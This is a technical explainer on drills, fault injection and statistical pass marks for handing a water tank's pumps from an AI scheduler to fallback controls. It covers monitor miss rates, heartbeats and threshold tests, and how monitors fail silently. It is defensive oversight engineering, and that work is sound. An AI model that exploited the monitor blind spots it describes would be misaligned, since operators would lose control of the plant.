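A drill starts with an injected fault. The handover succeeds when the fallback controller runs the pumps, the scheduler's commands no longer reach them, the gauge shows that the water level is under control, and a named person has accepted responsibility. To avoid a real flood, the company can add 1.4 m to the level shown on the screens while the water is at 2.2 m and leave the automatic cut-off connected to the true reading.

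Amazu and colleagues ran a similar exercise on a simulated formaldehyde plant with 92 participants in four groups, each with a different kind of support, including one with an AI adviser. The researchers injected a fault 60 seconds after the start. When the pressure control failed, they separately timed the switch to manual, the last adjustment of the valve and the clearing of the alarm. All three times start at the fault, so they include the detection delay. In the hardest scenario, participants had to keep a reactor from overheating for 18 minutes during a flood of alarms. A water company could copy the measurements, but the participants' times would be a poor guide to an experienced crew's because most of them were young engineers from a master's course.

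Some drills should take place at night. Kazemi, Haidarimoghadam and colleagues (2016), in *Effects of Shift Work on Cognitive Performance, Sleep Quality, and Sleepiness*, tested 60 petrochemical control-room staff before and after 12-hour shifts. On a 150-item attention test, staff pressed the key wrongly 1.55 times on average after a night shift and 0.95 times after a day shift. Their simple reaction times did not differ significantly. These were short computer tests in a quiet room, but they suggest that a night drill should check whether staff respond correctly, as well as how fast.

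Other drills should begin by disconnecting the vendor. CISA advises operators to assume that vendors, telecommunications and internet links will be unreliable in a conflict, Cybersecurity Dive reports. TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation* adds that operators should plan to work in isolation for weeks to months. Each drill must last long enough to trigger the fallback. If the scheduler sends a schedule every hour and the controller waits another ten minutes for a late one, a disconnection may have no visible effect for 70 minutes.

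The Australian Signals Directorate's *CI Fortify* (2026) recommends periodically isolating all vital systems together, because a test of only some may miss a dependency. A test of one tank might succeed only because staff can still log in through an office server that a full isolation would cut off. It also recommends a paper copy of the plan and automatic checks that alert staff if a connection reappears during isolation. WaterISAC's *CISA, Partners Publish OT Isolation Guidance* notes that many water utilities can't physically isolate every site, so they have to test the network boundaries they rely on instead.

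### Why an average response time misleads

The company should record each trial's missed faults, false alarms, successful handovers and total response time. Suppose nine drills take 12 minutes each and the tenth takes 45. The average is about 15 minutes, well within the 30 minutes available after an alarm at 3.6 m, but the 45-minute response would have been too slow to prevent a flood.

Missed faults make the average response time even less useful, because a fault that nobody notices has no response time and is left out. A monitor that misses all the slow, difficult faults can therefore have an excellent average. The company should count every miss as a trial that exceeded the time budget.

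*Compound AI System Reliability* (2026) describes an otherwise thorough design that tests 23 fault scenarios on a system of six AI components, using 100 trials for each scenario, with and without each protective measure. It reports average detection and recovery times with 95% confidence intervals. These intervals show how precise each average is, and they can be narrow even if a few trials took far too long. An operator would also want the slowest times and the share of trials that exceeded its time limit.

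### What 59, 60 and 300 trials can prove

The calculation for rare faults in the scheduler also applies to faults that the monitor misses. A monitor that misses 5% of faults has a 0.95⁶⁰, or 4.6%, chance of missing none in 60 independent trials. After 60 trials with no misses, the company can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 5%, but it can't rule out a rate such as 4%. To lower the limit to 1%, it needs about 300 trials with no misses.

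The same arithmetic works for response times. If only 95% of trials would finish within the time limit, the chance that 59 in a row do so is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. So if all 59 finish in time, the company can say with 95% confidence that at least 95% of such trials would. Nuclear engineers use this rule, which they call Wilks' formula. *Probabilistic risk bounds for the characterization of radiological contamination* (2017) lists 59 trials to show that at least 95% would succeed and 299 to show that at least 99% would, both at 95% confidence.

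The slowest of the 59 times is not the slowest possible. *Statistical considerations on safety analysis* criticises the method because repeating the trials may well produce a higher limit. If nothing has changed between two sets of 59 trials, the second set has an even chance of containing the slowest time overall.

A monitor that misses only 1% of faults still has a 45% chance of failing the 60-trial test, which allows no misses. The company could instead run 93 trials and allow one miss. That test supports the same 5% limit on the miss rate, and the same monitor would pass it about 76% of the time. But the company must choose the rule before testing. If it repeats the 60-trial test until the monitor passes, a monitor that misses 5% of faults has a 38% chance of passing within ten attempts.

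### A pass mark for the tank

At maximum inflow, the water takes 30 minutes to reach the overflow limit from 3.6 m, and 11 minutes 40 seconds from a cut-off at 4.15 m. The pass marks below are three minutes shorter than these times, to allow for the valve slowing with age.

| Test | Amount | Pass mark | What a pass supports, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor on live data | 90 days | No false alarms | A false-alarm interval of at least 30 days |
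| Injected faults on the rig | 300 trials | No misses | A miss rate of at most about 1% |
| Automatic cut-off | 299 trials | Flow stops within 8 min 40 s every time | At least 99% of such trials would pass |
| Drills with staff | 59 trials | Flow stops within 27 min every time | At least 95% of such trials would pass |

The rig can complete the cut-off trials in under two days of continuous running. The drills would take about a year if five crews each did one a month. A small utility could start with 22 drills. If all of them succeed, the utility can claim with 90% confidence that the success rate is at least 90%.

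Staff can pass the drills with up to 5% of their responses late. With ten dangerous faults a year, that could mean one late response every two years, so the cut-off has to meet a stricter standard. If the cut-off failed 1% of the time, independently of the staff, both would fail on the same fault about once in 200 years. That estimate multiplies the two failure rates, which the company can't do if the staff and the cut-off rely on the same gauge.

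### What these numbers leave out

The 1% limit applies only to faults like those the company injected. For example, 300 successful tests with frozen gauges and late data provide no evidence that the monitoring would catch a schedule with the wrong time zone. Past incidents and near misses, including those at other operators, are the best source of ideas for new tests.

Similar trials also provide less evidence than the same number of independent ones. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* recommends grouping generated tests by cause, so that variants of one fault aren't mistaken for broad coverage. Suppose the 60 trials consist of 12 kinds of fault with five variants each, and the monitor catches either all five variants of a kind or none. The company then has only 12 independent trials, and the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 5% to 22%.

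Staff who expect a drill will watch the screens more closely and may already have the procedure open. The company can vary the day and hour, tell only a safety observer, and compare the results with announced drills. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also recommends measuring takeovers under a realistic workload, so some drills should happen while staff are dealing with a burst pipe or frequent phone calls.

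A vendor's update can outdate the results overnight. The company should store the model's version identifier with every result, and repeat the rig tests when the identifier changes or a replay test shows a difference. The drills remain more useful after an update because they mostly test people, switches and valves.

### Published results from infrastructure test rigs

Few published tests in operational technology follow a fault from injection to containment. Most measure detection, and they use cyberattacks instead of faulty AI models.

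*SRLR* (2025) compares several detectors on a simulated malicious controller in the system that keeps a power grid's frequency steady. The best neural-network detector caught about 99% of the attack data, and about 99% of what it flagged was attack data. Another caught all of the attack data, but only 16% of what it flagged was attack data. A detector that raised the alarm continuously would also catch all of it, just as the image monitor in the landing experiment caught every error by rejecting every picture.

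The same study uses data from the Secure Water Treatment testbed (SWaT), a small working water plant in Singapore. *Spatio-Temporal Attention Graph Neural Network* (2026) reports that the plant's six treatment stages produce about five gallons (19 litres) a minute and that the 2015 data include 41 controlled attacks. *SRLR* reports that the test set has 449,919 samples, 12.14% of them recorded under attack.

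A monitor's miss rate should be estimated from the 41 attacks, because thousands of samples from one attack are not independent trials. Even a monitor that detected all 41 could have a true miss rate of about 7%. The high share of attack data in the test set also inflates the share of alarms that are correct. The monitor that was right in only about 1 alarm in 100 when faults were rare would be right in 93% of its alarms on this test set.

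### When the monitor itself fails

A monitor can keep running on stale data, stop without anyone noticing, or have the wrong threshold. In each case the screen may look the same as when nothing is wrong.

*Adaptive Fault Injection Planning for Multi-Layer Self-Healing AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports four fault injections on real computing hardware. In one, a monitor accepted a corrupted reading without checking it against its thresholds or live sensor data. In another, a network fault bypassed the equipment's own fault reports, but a statistical threshold caught it. When the researchers injected two environmental faults together, the software issued two separate maintenance recommendations instead of recognising a single cooling failure. Four experiments are too few to establish a failure rate, but they show why the water company should corrupt the monitor's own inputs during tests.

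A heartbeat is a regular signal that shows the monitor is still running. The tank's monitor could send one every minute to a separate timer in the company's controller, and the timer would alert staff after three missed signals. Each heartbeat should include the time of the newest gauge reading and a count of completed checks. Otherwise, the monitor could keep sending heartbeats while it checked the same old reading for hours.

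The position of the heartbeat matters too. *RTL Fault Injection of a Deployed Graph Neural Network Trigger* (2026) simulated 1,442,840 bit errors in a neural-network circuit that selects data for a particle-physics experiment. The existing monitors could detect a deadlock, a complete stop in processing, in only one part of the circuit. The researchers suggest adding a monitor at the final output, although it would react more slowly because data leave the circuit less often. At the tank, a heartbeat from the alarm program likewise doesn't prove that its alarms reach the control room.

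A heartbeat can't reveal a wrong threshold. If someone raised the alarm level from 3.6 to 4.3 m during a storm and forgot to change it back, the monitor would run normally but its alarm would sound 23 minutes late. The company can find this mistake with a daily test signal that briefly replaces the monitor's input with 3.65 m, which should cause an alarm, and then 3.55 m, which should not. A test at 4.4 m would miss it because that level is above both thresholds. The test signal needs a label that stops it from switching the pumps, so the company must test the connection to the pumps separately.

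The interval between tests determines how long a hidden failure lasts. With a daily test, a wrong threshold goes unnoticed for 12 hours on average, and with a monthly test for about 15 days. If ten dangerous faults occur a year, the chance that at least one occurs before a test reveals the wrong threshold is about 1% with daily tests and about 34% with monthly ones.
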